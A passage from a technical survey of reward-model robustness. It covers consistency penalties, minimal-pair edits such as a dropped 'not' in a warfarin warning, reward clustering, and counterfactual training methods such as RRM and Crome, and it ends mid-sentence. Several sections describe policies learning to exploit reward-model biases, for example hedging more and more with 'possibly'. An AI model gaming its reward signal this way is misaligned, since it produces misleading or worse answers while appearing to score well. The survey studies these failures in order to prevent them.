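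The penalised model may instead have become less sensitive to real differences between responses. The Chat Hard results give some reason to take this seriously. After subtracting the losses from paraphrasing, accuracy on paraphrased items is about 64% for the standard model and 60% for the penalised one. Paraphrasing removes clues that depend on exact wording, so if those clues explained the whole decline, the gap should have closed on the paraphrased items, but it stayed at about 4 points. However, a paraphrase usually keeps a response's approximate length and layout, which can also be accidental clues.

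Memorisation is unlikely to have inflated these two models' scores. Both were trained on HelpSteer2, not RewardBench, and they started from the same language model. Any inflation would have to come from tendencies that happen to raise scores on both datasets.

Wu and colleagues deliberately left edits that change the meaning to other studies, so their results can't settle the matter. The test that would do so is not complicated:

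1. Take a few thousand responses and make two altered versions of each, a paraphrase and a one-word change that makes the response wrong. Have people confirm that the first kept its quality and the second did not.
2. Score all three versions with reward models that differ only in the penalty weight, for example 0, 1, 10 and 100.
3. For each model, record how often the original beats the wrong version, and divide the typical gap between those two by the typical gap between the original and its paraphrase.

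If the penalty removes only unwanted behavior, the first figure should hold steady as the penalty's weight grows, and the ratio, which corrects for the penalty's effect on scale, should rise. A fall in the first figure would mean that the model is losing sensitivity to errors. With 1,400 responses and an accuracy of around 80%, a 3-point difference would be about twice its standard error, or more if the analysis compares the models item by item.

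The edits are easy to make, and most of the effort goes into having people check them. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) uses simple rules to change words for colour, number, size or position in image captions, and builds 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds on one processor core. For longer reasoning, Shihab and colleagues had Llama-3-70B insert a plausible mistake in the middle of a correct solution. In a reviewed sample of 200, 98% kept the style of the original, and all of the validated ones reached a wrong answer.

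Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Reward Under Attack*, but without a smoothed model. They made both kinds of edit to solutions scored by two process reward models. They required the score to stay stable when only the style changed and to drop sharply when the logic broke. Both models met the first requirement, with rephrasing or padding a solution changing the score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases.

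That doesn't necessarily contradict the 47.6% that Shihab and colleagues report for the same Qwen model, because the two studies count differently. For example, a rise from 0.50 to 0.56 is less than 0.1 in absolute terms but more than 10% in relative terms. The studies also used different padding.

The second requirement, that scores fall when a solution contains an error, was harder to meet. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted false assumptions into solutions, the Qwen model's score often fell by a full point, the largest drop possible, but many other corrupted solutions kept nearly all of their score. The Skywork model's score changes were more spread out and smaller overall. Steady scores under rewording therefore didn't guarantee lower scores for errors, although nothing in the results suggests that the steadiness prevented them.

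### Deleted questions and altered numbers

Neither those two models nor the standard reward models in the remaining tests were trained to be smooth, so smoothing can't explain the errors they miss. The failures do show that some reward models have little sensitivity to errors even without smoothing, which could reduce it further.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) edited the question instead of the answer. They collected 32 solutions to each of many maths problems and measured how much each edit changed a Skywork reward model's score for each solution. Deleting the question changed the scores least. Substituting a different question changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them most, especially on the word problems in GSM8K.

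So the question did affect the model's scores. A solution that multiplies 12 by 7 conflicts with a question whose numbers have been changed to 31 and 5, but not with a missing question. A large change in score is also usually appropriate when the numbers are altered, because the old solution no longer answers the new question. The measurements give only the size of the change, so they don't show how often the score fell as it should.

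Xu and colleagues also used the damaged inputs for best-of-n sampling. The table shows average accuracy on four maths tests. The Skywork models picked from 16 solutions written by a strong maths model, and the Llama models picked from 8 written by a much weaker general model.

| Reward model | No selection | Correct question | Question deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
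| Skywork, 7 billion | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama, scores whole solutions | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama, scores each step | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Without the question, the reward models kept 71% to 93% of the improvement from selection. A reader could often spot the faulty solution without seeing the question, because all candidates answer the same question and a written solution usually repeats the numbers it needs. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on whether they are coherent, not on whether they follow from the question.

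The wrong question did much more harm, and with the Llama models it made selection slightly worse than no selection. But the effect depends on the model. When Tiwari and colleagues tried the same swap, the Skywork model's score typically fell by about 0.8, while the Qwen model's hardly changed. A policy trained against the Qwen model might therefore get a high score by flawlessly solving an easier problem. In the original example, that would mean answering correctly about paracetamol when the user had asked about ibuprofen.

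### Similar questions with different answers

In an earlier study, *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) made much smaller changes to the question. They paired prompts that look alike but need different answers, which they call contrast instructions. For example, one prompt asks what RAM stands for in computing, and the other asks about ROM. A good reward model should score "Random Access Memory" above "Read-Only Memory" for the first prompt. It should also score "Random Access Memory" higher for the first prompt than for the second.

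They built such pairs from four datasets, covering question answering, translation, summaries and paraphrases of tweets. To find prompts that were similar but not equivalent, they kept pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. Reward models based on LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, chose the right response 53.6% of the time and the right prompt 49.4% of the time. The human scores were 82.8% and 81.7%, but they came from three of the researchers, who voted on 100 examples. The same reward models were right on 75.6% of ordinary test pairs, so the usual evaluation did not reveal the problem.

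One remedy that Shen and colleagues tried is a kind of smoothing. When the reward model scores a response, their method finds training examples with a similarity of at least 0.95 and replaces the score with an average over them, weighted by similarity. They combined this with training on responses in which a program had swapped words for synonyms. Together, the two raised the figures to 57.3% and 54.1%, with the averaging contributing 0.8 and 0.4 points of the increase.

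Smoothing therefore slightly improved the models' ability to tell similar cases apart, probably because the radius was small. The averaging covered only very close neighbours, while the contrasting prompts were at most 0.9 similar, so it could cancel noise without often mixing in the contrasting case.

A reversal can be closer than that. Suppose A scores 3.0, B scores −1.6, both are in the training data and their similarity is 0.96, the value Frias measured for a reversed drug instruction. The averaged scores are

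$$\frac{3.0+0.96\times(-1.6)}{1.96}\approx 0.75\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{-1.6+0.96\times 3.0}{1.96}\approx 0.65$$

The gap shrinks from 4.6 to about 0.1. The same method that helped with RAM and ROM would nearly erase the warning about warfarin.

Shen and colleagues also trained a reward model directly on contrast instructions, which made it more sensitive to the prompt, and used it to train a policy. In a human comparison on 500 questions, evaluators preferred this policy's answers 42.2% of the time and the standard policy's 31.1% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. The new policy's answers were more useful but hardly more factual, rated 50.0% for factuality compared with 49.1% for the standard policy's.

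### Subtle errors in the answer

Contrast instructions change the prompt, and the two responses can differ in every word. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests errors in the response itself. Its opening example is close to a minimal pair, in which a correct sentence explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition and a wrong version says "entanglement" instead. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the correct sentence 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means a 50.2% probability of preferring the correct sentence. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored higher than both, at 4.66.

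RM-Bench contains 1,327 items on chat, code, maths and safety. For the chat items, GPT-4o wrote correct answers and then versions with factual errors, and people checked both. For code and maths, the benchmark pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one from the same model, so the two can differ in many words. Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with markdown formatting. "Normal" accuracy compares responses in the same style. "Easy" accuracy compares a correct response in a more elaborate style with an incorrect one in a plainer style, and "Hard" accuracy does the reverse. Normal accuracy measures sensitivity to errors most directly, because style can't help or mislead the reward model much.

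The best model of 2024 got about three quarters of the Normal comparisons right and did worse than chance on the Hard ones. The table shows that those results are now out of date. The newer scores come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
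| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, with corrected pairs added | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The 2025 models use the plain Bradley-Terry loss, with no smoothness term, and differ from the earlier models in their data. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs, had people verify a small part using search engines and other tools, and used language models guided by those human labels to check much of the rest. The team kept about 26 million pairs. The model in the last row was also trained on pairs that had failed the checks, with their labels reversed. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model.

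These scores show that one reward model can resist the influence of style and still detect most errors, at least on this benchmark. They don't show how it would score A and B, because many RM-Bench pairs are far from minimal and accuracy records only which response won, not by how much. RM-Bench's prompts come from public collections and the training pairs came from more than 40 public sources, so they may overlap.

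*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces the Skywork-Reward-V2 results for context and adds an experiment relevant to the consistency penalty. The experiment changed the training of a 9-billion-parameter reward model to reduce its bias towards style. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 52.6%, Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 82.0%, and Normal accuracy barely changed, from 70.6% to 71.2%. Easy accuracy fell because the model no longer benefited from style when style favoured the right answer, but the model was no worse at finding errors when style was equal.

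Wu and colleagues believe something similar happened to their penalised model, but they used a different method and report no comparison with style held equal. Even a steady Normal score would not rule out that a model had become worse at catching errors as short as a single "not", because its results on longer errors could keep the average up.

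## Equal scores for equally good answers

The consistency penalty pulls the score of a response towards the score of one paraphrase of it. A more ambitious aim is to give all equally good answers to a prompt the same score, whether or not they are paraphrases, and to let the score jump wherever quality changes. This reward is a step function, flat within each level of quality.

Text A ("It is not safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin") and its paraphrase, text C, would get the same score, while text B, which lacks the "not", would get a lower one. Because A and B differ by only one word, that drop in score breaks any tight Lipschitz limit.

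In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) try to approximate a step function by grouping an existing reward model's scores into a few levels. Their method needs no retraining.

### Two measures in place of accuracy

Viswanathan and colleagues evaluate reward models with two probabilities. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal responses scores higher. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses get the same score. Both depend on a tolerance $\epsilon$, the smallest gap that counts as a difference. If $u$ is the true quality of a response and $r$ its score, then

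$$D(\epsilon)=P\big(r(a)-r(b)>\epsilon \mid u(a)>u(b)\big)$$

$$S(\epsilon)=P\big(|r(a)-r(b)|<\epsilon \mid u(a)=u(b)\big)$$

Without a tolerance, almost every reward model would have a specificity of zero, because two computed scores are rarely exactly equal. A larger tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability, because small score differences no longer count even when they rank the answers correctly.

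Accuracy on a set of pairs that includes ties is a weighted average of discriminative ability and specificity. Most benchmarks contain no ties, so they measure only discriminative ability. In an example about Wimbledon, one reward model had a discriminative ability of 83.3% but a specificity of 25%. If three in ten pairs were ties, its overall accuracy would be about 66%.

Low specificity is harmful because GRPO enlarges even tiny differences in score. If equally good responses differ by hundredths of a point, the policy learns to produce more of whatever raised the score.

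### A ceiling for continuous scores

A reward model can rank every unequal pair correctly and still be oversensitive. Suppose every answer is either good or bad, with scores scaled so that a good answer is worth 1 and a bad one 0. The model's score for each answer is this value plus an independent error, equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Good answers then score between 0.5 and 1.5 and bad ones between −0.5 and 0.5, so the model always ranks good answers above bad ones.

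The difference between two such errors lies between −1 and 1, and small differences are the most likely. It is larger than $\epsilon$ in size with probability $(1-\epsilon)^2$, which gives

$$S(\epsilon)=1-(1-\epsilon)^2=\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$$

The gap between a good answer and a bad one is 1 plus the difference between their errors. It fails to exceed $\epsilon$ with probability $\epsilon^2/2$, so

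$$D(\epsilon)=1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}$$

Even though the ranking is perfect, the average of $S$ and $D$ is at most 5/6. It reaches this maximum at a tolerance of $\epsilon=2/3$, where specificity is 8/9 and discriminative ability is 7/9.

A cut-off at 0.5 that turns every score into "good" or "bad" reaches 100% on both measures. If the cut-off is at 0.75 instead, a quarter of the good answers fall below it, discriminative ability drops to 75%, and two good answers get the same reward only 62.5% of the time. If ties between good answers are as common as ties between bad ones, a cut-off beats the 5/6 ceiling only when it is within about 0.18 of the midpoint, and developers don't know where the midpoint is for a new prompt.

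### Clustering with dropout

Viswanathan and colleagues look for the levels in each group of responses separately.

1. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, eight in the training experiments.
2. The reward model scores each response four times with dropout, at a rate of 2%. The spread of the four scores gives an estimate $\sigma_i$ of how uncertain the score is.
3. For each pair of responses, the algorithm treats the two rewards as normally distributed around scores $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$. It then calculates the probability that they are within a distance $\Delta$ of each other:

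$$P(|r_i-r_j|<\Delta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

4. It merges responses into clusters in which every pair has a probability above a threshold $p^*$.
5. It sorts the clusters by their mean score and gives all responses in a cluster the cluster's rank as their reward.

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The sharp reward model from the earlier comparison scored A, B and C at 3.0, −1.6 and 2.5. If each score has an uncertainty of 0.3, then with $\Delta=1$ and $p^*=0.8$, the probability for A and C is 0.88, so they merge. For A and B it is practically zero. The rewards become 2, 1 and 2, so A no longer scores higher than the equally good C, and B is still penalized for the missing "not".

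The result depends heavily on $\Delta$, which Viswanathan and colleagues chose for each reward model with the help of just 13 handwritten prompts. They used 10 for both generations of Skywork-Reward, 5 for GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM. If Skywork's scores were accurate log-odds, a gap of 10 would mean that annotators preferred one answer about 22,000 times as often as the other. The gap of 4.6 between A and B would then disappear unless the dropout scores varied widely. The choice of 10 suggests that Skywork's real scores are much more spread out than accurate log-odds would be, so A and B might remain separate levels, but nobody seems to have checked such pairs.

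The dropout estimate may not contribute much. Results were nearly the same with 3 scores per response as with 12, though specificity in that comparison was only about 43%, barely above the unclustered model's 42%. The extra scoring slowed training from 64 to 56 prompts per minute.

### Results on tied answers

The "Ties" part of the benchmark RewardBench 2 contains prompts with one or more correct responses and at least three wrong ones. Viswanathan and colleagues treated all correct responses to a prompt as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad. They counted two scores as equal if they differed by less than 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt. Each cell gives the result for the raw scores, then for the clustered scores.

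| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 70.8% → 74.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 71.7% → 73.2% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 69.2% → 80.6% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 64.4% → 70.7% |

The average improved for all four models, but it counts a missed difference and an invented one as equally bad. For each point of discriminative ability lost, clustering gained about 2.5 points of specificity for three of the models and 5.6 for the original Skywork-Reward. Anyone who considers a missed difference three times as serious as an invented one would keep the raw scores for the first three models.

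The loss is clearer in the benchmark's own accuracy measure, which counts a prompt as correct only if every correct response outscores every wrong one. Merging a single correct response with a wrong one therefore makes the whole prompt count as wrong. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork-Reward and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM.

Some of the measured oversensitivity may also be legitimate. Two wrong answers can be wrong to different degrees, and a reward model that gives the less wrong answer a higher score loses specificity under these rules.

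### Training on clustered scores

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether clustering prevents reward hacking by planting a harmless style preference in a reward model. They sampled responses to prompts with checkable instructions, then sorted the responses by whether they followed the instructions and whether they used hedges such as "possibly" and "maybe". In most training pairs, a correct response beat an incorrect one in the same style. In the other 10% or 20%, the responses were equally correct and the hedged one won.

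With 20% style pairs, a policy trained on the raw scores first got better at the task and then worse, while it hedged more and more. When given a riddle about a place that is easy to get into and hard to leave, the policy at first answered "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar" and later used "possibly" in most of its sentences. With clustered scores, the policy hedged less, kept its accuracy on the task and settled on a sensible answer. Clipping the most extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well with 10% style pairs but failed badly with 20%.

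This experiment suits clustering because the planted preference is weaker than the preference for correct answers, and hedges never affect correctness. In medical or legal advice, a "probably" can be part of the correct answer, so clustering would cancel a small deserved penalty for removing a hedge as well as a small unearned gain.

In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the four reward models from the table and no answer checker. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from real user conversations. The rest came from the maths sets GSM8K and MATH and from a set of checkable instructions like those in IFEval, a test of instruction-following. They tried each reward model with two weights for the Kullback-Leibler penalty, with three runs per setting, and compared results on GSM8K, MATH and IFEval, which gave 24 comparisons. Clustering was better by more than one standard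 deviation in 10, and they report no significant loss in the other 14.

"No significant loss" is a weak finding when each setting has only three runs, as some of the MATH results show. The policy scored 47.2% before training.

| Reward model | Penalty weight | Raw scores | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 0.01 | 48.0% ± 1.3 | 49.6% ± 0.5 |
| Skywork-Reward | 0.05 | 51.9% ± 0.3 | 52.6% ± 0.4 |
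| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 0.01 | 50.1% ± 1.6 | 47.8% ± 1.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 0.05 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 33.4% ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5% ± 0.9 | 45.9% ± 1.4 |
| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5% ± 0.3 | 49.0% ± 0.5 |

Clustering helped most clearly for GRM with the weak penalty, where training on raw scores made the policy worse and clustering recovered most of the loss. With Skywork-Reward-V2, clustering did worse at both weights. The 33.4% comes from one failed run, in which the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the actual question. Policies trained on raw scores sometimes failed in the same way, so clustering may not have caused it. Even so, these results give little reason to use clustering with that model.

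### When the levels overlap

The theory behind the 5/6 ceiling assumes that errors are never larger than half the gap between quality levels. This is roughly true on RewardBench 2 Ties. If the scores for a prompt span the range from −0.5 to 1.5, the 10% tolerance equals 0.2 gaps, and the formulas predict a discriminative ability of 98% and a specificity of 36%. The measured discriminative ability was 93% to 99%, and the measured specificity was 35% to 45%.

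On harder questions, the scores of correct and wrong answers overlap. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model built for maths, to score 750 answers to difficult maths problems. A cut-off of 1 accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. Raising the cut-off to 7 reduced these shares to 62.4% and 18.1%.

These figures combine many problems, and the theory allows the levels to differ between prompts. But Tao and colleagues also compared answers to the same prompt. Under the assumption, a correct answer should always outscore a wrong one, but on average it did so only 79% of the time.

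Viswanathan and colleagues extend the theory to normally distributed errors, which can be of any size. Let $\rho$ be the gap between the levels divided by the standard deviation of the errors. The raw scores put a good and a bad answer in the right order with probability $\Phi(\rho/\sqrt2)$. With a cut-off halfway between the levels, the good answer scores above it and the bad one below it with probability $\Phi(\rho/2)^2$. The next table shows the results for three reward models, starting with one that is right 79% of the time.

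| Raw scores in the right order | Right order after the cut-off | Merged | Wrong order after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 51.2% | 40.7% | 8.1% |
| 95% | 77.0% | 21.5% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 90.3% | 9.5% | 0.2% |

The cut-off makes wrong orderings much rarer, from 21% to 8.1% in the first row, which helps when training pushes a policy to exploit errors. But it also stops the weakest model from separating two fifths of the good and bad answers. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the average of specificity and discriminative ability, which again gives the two measures equal weight, still improves for every $\rho$ and every tolerance below 1.

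The levels are most likely to overlap on minimal pairs. In RM-Bench's example about Schrödinger's cat, the factual error lowered the score by 0.01 points and extra length raised it by 0.19. Any $\Delta$ wide enough to remove the effect of length would also remove the effect of the factual error.

The blunt reward model from the earlier comparison scored A, B and C at 3.0, 2.9 and 2.5. Clustering with the same settings as before merges these three answers too, because it can only preserve a distinction that the reward model already makes clearly. Suppose the group also contains an irrelevant answer that scores 0. With the raw scores, GRPO gives A an advantage of 0.73 and B an advantage of 0.65. After clustering, both get 0.58, so training reinforces the dangerous answer as strongly as the correct one. Best-of-n sampling would pick A from the raw scores, but after clustering it picks among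 A, B and C at random.

The theory also assumes that errors are independent from one answer to the next, but reward models make the same errors repeatedly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five strong reward models had persistent biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and a preference for the styles of particular models. A policy can learn these biases, and several small ones can add up to more than $\Delta$ and lift an answer into a higher cluster. Dropout is unlikely to reveal the biases, because a network that favours long answers will probably still favour them with 2% of its units switched off.

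### Does training need the variation?

Reinforcement learning depends on variation in reward, which clustering deliberately removes. Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the scores over responses sampled from the policy, which equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two sampled responses. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance, so the lower bound doubles if the variance falls to an eighth.

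They tested the effect on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. One reward model ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were close together, with a variance of 0.11. The true reward rose much more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. Those models ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly and had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. With enough training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner with the less accurate models and could fall as the policy began to exploit their errors.

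Whether clustering slows learning in this way depends on which variation it removes. In the two-level example, the errors contribute a variance of 1/12, and the difference between good and bad answers contributes $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of good answers. Quality accounts for 75% of the variance if half the answers are good, and 36% if 5% are good. At 5%, a group of eight has a 66% chance of containing no good answer. In such a group, raw scores would train the policy only on errors, while perfect clustering would give it no signal.

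Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that clustering could slow learning and lower a policy's peak ability. They respond with experiments in which policies kept the benefits of the reward models and rarely broke down. But the experiments used one starting model and one training algorithm, and given the losses with Skywork-Reward-V2, it remains unclear whether clustering has these effects.

In *ReDit* (2025), Wei, Yu and colleagues found that even meaningless variation in rewards can help. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on rewards from simple rules, such as whether the final answer was correct, and added a small random number to each reward. Accuracy on MATH rose from 48.0% to 52.6%, and on GSM8K from 89.1% to 90.8%. With the noise, 1,000 training steps gave better results than 9,000 without it. Adding noise to the continuous scores of a reward model made no difference.

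The noise gives equally good answers different rewards, which seems to contradict the case for clustering. In a group where every answer is wrong, the noise is the only variation left, and GRPO scales it up to the size of a real difference in quality. But Wei and colleagues drew each random number independently of the text, so its effects on the policy tend to cancel out over many updates, whereas a reward model's preference for long answers pushes the policy the same way every time. The gains may also depend on the policy, since earlier research found that Qwen models can improve even with random rewards. Llama and Mistral models also showed gains, but they were tested only on GSM8K.

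Tao and colleagues keep the steps but let the score vary within each one. An automatic checker compares the final answer with a reference to decide which step it belongs to. The reward model's scores, rescaled to a narrow range, then rank the answers within each step. With a range of 0.1 on either side, rejected answers score between −0.1 and 0.1 and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1, so style can't lift a rejected answer above an accepted one. On maths problems with answers that are hard to check automatically, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 when trained with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone.

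Part of that gain may come from correcting the checker rather than from ranking equally good answers. On a separate set of such problems, the checker used in training recognised only 38.6% of the correct answers, and the reward model can rank the wrongly rejected ones above the other rejected answers. Tao and colleagues also gave more weight to prompts where the reward model's scores varied widely. When all answers in a group are on the same level, the reward model alone decides which ones to reinforce, so its biases affect training again.

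The warfarin question has no reference answer that a simple program could compare with A and B, so the reward model itself would have to produce the jump in score between them. It can learn to do this only from training data in which a single word decides which answer is preferred.

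## Training on edits that do and do not change meaning

Ordinary preference data rarely contains two answers that differ by one word, so several research groups make such pairs by editing existing answers. They call the results counterfactual data because each edited text shows what an answer would look like with only one property changed. The reward model should score the original higher if the edit damages the answer, and score the two equally if the edit changes only the wording. A Lipschitz limit restricts how much any small edit can change the score, whereas these methods try to specify which edits should change it.

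### An objective with two sides

Take a response $y$, a version $y_{\text{same}}$ with a meaning-preserving edit, and a version $y_{\text{worse}}$ with an edit that makes it wrong. A general objective adds two terms to the usual preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{same}})\big)^2+\beta\max\big(0,\;m-[r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{worse}})]\big)$$

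The term weighted by $\alpha$ is the consistency penalty that Wu and colleagues used. The term weighted by $\beta$ requires the original to outscore the damaged version by at least $m$ points, and adds $\beta$ to the loss for each point it falls short. Neither term requires a measure of distance between texts.

For the warfarin question, let $y$ be text A ("It is not safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin"), let $y_{\text{same}}$ be text C, which paraphrases A, and let $y_{\text{worse}}$ be text B, which lacks the "not". Suppose the preference data pairs A only with an irrelevant answer that scores 0, and set $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $m=4$.

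| Reward model | Scores of A, B, C | Preference loss | Paraphrase penalty | Missing margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 3.0, −1.6, 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Blunt | 3.0, 2.9, 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 3.90 | 4.20 |
| Flat | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 0.05 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Sharp, divided by ten | 0.30, −0.16, 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 3.54 | 4.10 |

The flat model has the lowest loss without the margin, although it doesn't distinguish the warning from its reversal. Adding the margin gives the sharp model by far the lowest loss. The margin also raises the loss of a model that reduces the paraphrase penalty by shrinking all its scores. Balanced Adversarial Training has a similar structure, but it compares distances between a classifier's internal states instead of scores.

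The margin $m$ is difficult to choose. Deleting "not" from a warning may warrant a drop of 4 points or more, while deleting "generally" from a legal answer may warrant a drop of half a point. A developer could avoid choosing a margin by applying the ordinary preference loss to $y$ and $y_{\text{worse}}$, but the label would then record only that the edited version is worse, not by how much.

### Moving answers between prompts

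An early method of this kind, RRM ("robust reward model"; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), moved whole answers to other prompts without editing them. This was meant to keep the reward model from relying on features that help an answer win whatever the question is. For example, if 80% of the winning answers in a dataset are longer than their rivals, a reward model can be 80% accurate just by picking the longer answer.

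Their procedure gives each training example two random partners, which makes six answers available for the original prompt. These form 15 pairs:

- One is the original pair, which keeps its label.
- Eight contain one answer written for this prompt and one written for another. The answer written for this prompt wins.
- Six contain two answers to other prompts, which tie.

In the tied pairs, a long answer to the wrong question is rated no better than a short one, so length alone no longer predicts the label. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Liu and colleagues also used the reward models to train policies. The policy trained with the new model had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.49% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 33.46% for the policy trained with the ordinary model.

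All 14 added pairs contain at least one off-topic answer, so a reward model could label them correctly from the topic alone. A and B would both beat a recipe for bread, and they would tie as answers to a question about orchids. Whether the model learns to score the "not" correctly still depends on the original pairs.

The rule that any on-topic answer beats an off-topic one also assumes that rejected answers are still acceptable. That is doubtful for B, which is more dangerous than an off-topic recipe for bread.

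### Making an answer better or worse in one respect

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, does include edits that should change the score.

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for the task, such as factuality and relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these qualities, while changing as little else as possible. The better version wins the comparison.
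3. The procedure also places pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. A filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

Pairing the same two answers with an unrelated question helps cancel the side effects of rewriting. Suppose Gemini makes an answer clearer but also longer. The clearer version is labeled better for the original question, but the two versions are labeled a tie for the unrelated question, which discourages the reward model from rewarding length by itself.

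For a tie with score difference $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]\approx \ln 2+\frac{\Delta^2}{8}$$

where the approximation holds for small $\Delta$. A tie therefore acts like a consistency penalty with a weight of 1/8, far gentler than the weight of 10 that Wu and colleagues used (though their preference data and main loss were different).

Crome does not need a list of irrelevant qualities. In an idealised model, its error depends mainly on the number of relevant qualities, $k$. Part of the error bound grows with $\sqrt{\log(k+\ell)/m}$, where $\ell$ is the number of irrelevant qualities and $m$ is now the number of edited examples. If $k$ is small, raising $\ell$ from a thousand to a million roughly doubles the number of examples needed to keep this part of the bound the same. But the proof assumes that each edit changes exactly one relevant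 quality, and edits made by language models can only approximate this.

The next table compares three Bradley-Terry reward models built on the language model Gemma-2-9B. All used the preference dataset UltraFeedback, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
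| RewardBench, Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| reWordBench (altered texts) | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

Crome was more accurate than ordinary training on altered texts and on the original texts in three of the four categories, though RRM still did better than Crome on Chat Hard. The consistency penalty, by contrast, lowered accuracy on the original texts in all four categories. Crome's results are encouraging evidence that reducing one kind of error need not increase the other, but the two experiments used different data, and neither benchmark isolates deletions of a single "not".

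Part of Crome's gain may come from Gemini's knowledge, which the rewrites pass on to the reward model. For reward models that read both answers at once, replacing Gemini with the open model Gemma-3-27B cut Crome's lead over RRM from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* reasonably presents the remaining lead as a sign that the method works with a weaker editor, but the drop suggests that the quality of the edits matters a great deal.

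The same work tried other kinds of tie. In one, a language model paraphrased an answer. In another, it rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping the worse answer's style. Adding any kind of tie gave better results than training on the quality-changing edits alone. Ties based on unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, and ties based on matched content gave the best results on reWordBench.

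Crome also did well at best-of-n sampling. GPT-4 compared the answers Crome picked with those an ordinary reward model picked. With 4 candidates, Crome's answers won 28% of comparisons and lost 14%, and with 32 they won 45% and lost 22%. The rest were ties. Crome won about two thirds of the decided comparisons in both cases, so the results show that it is a better judge, but not that its relative advantage grows with more candidates.

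### Using surface edits as a test

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edits to decide how much each preference pair should count in training. They edit the surface of the chosen answer, for example by removing bold text or filler phrases, and leave the rejected answer alone. During training they repeatedly measure how much these edits change the gap between the two. For pair $i$, the sensitivity $s_i$ is the average absolute change, plus a penalty for edits that put the rejected answer ahead. The pair's weight in the preference loss is

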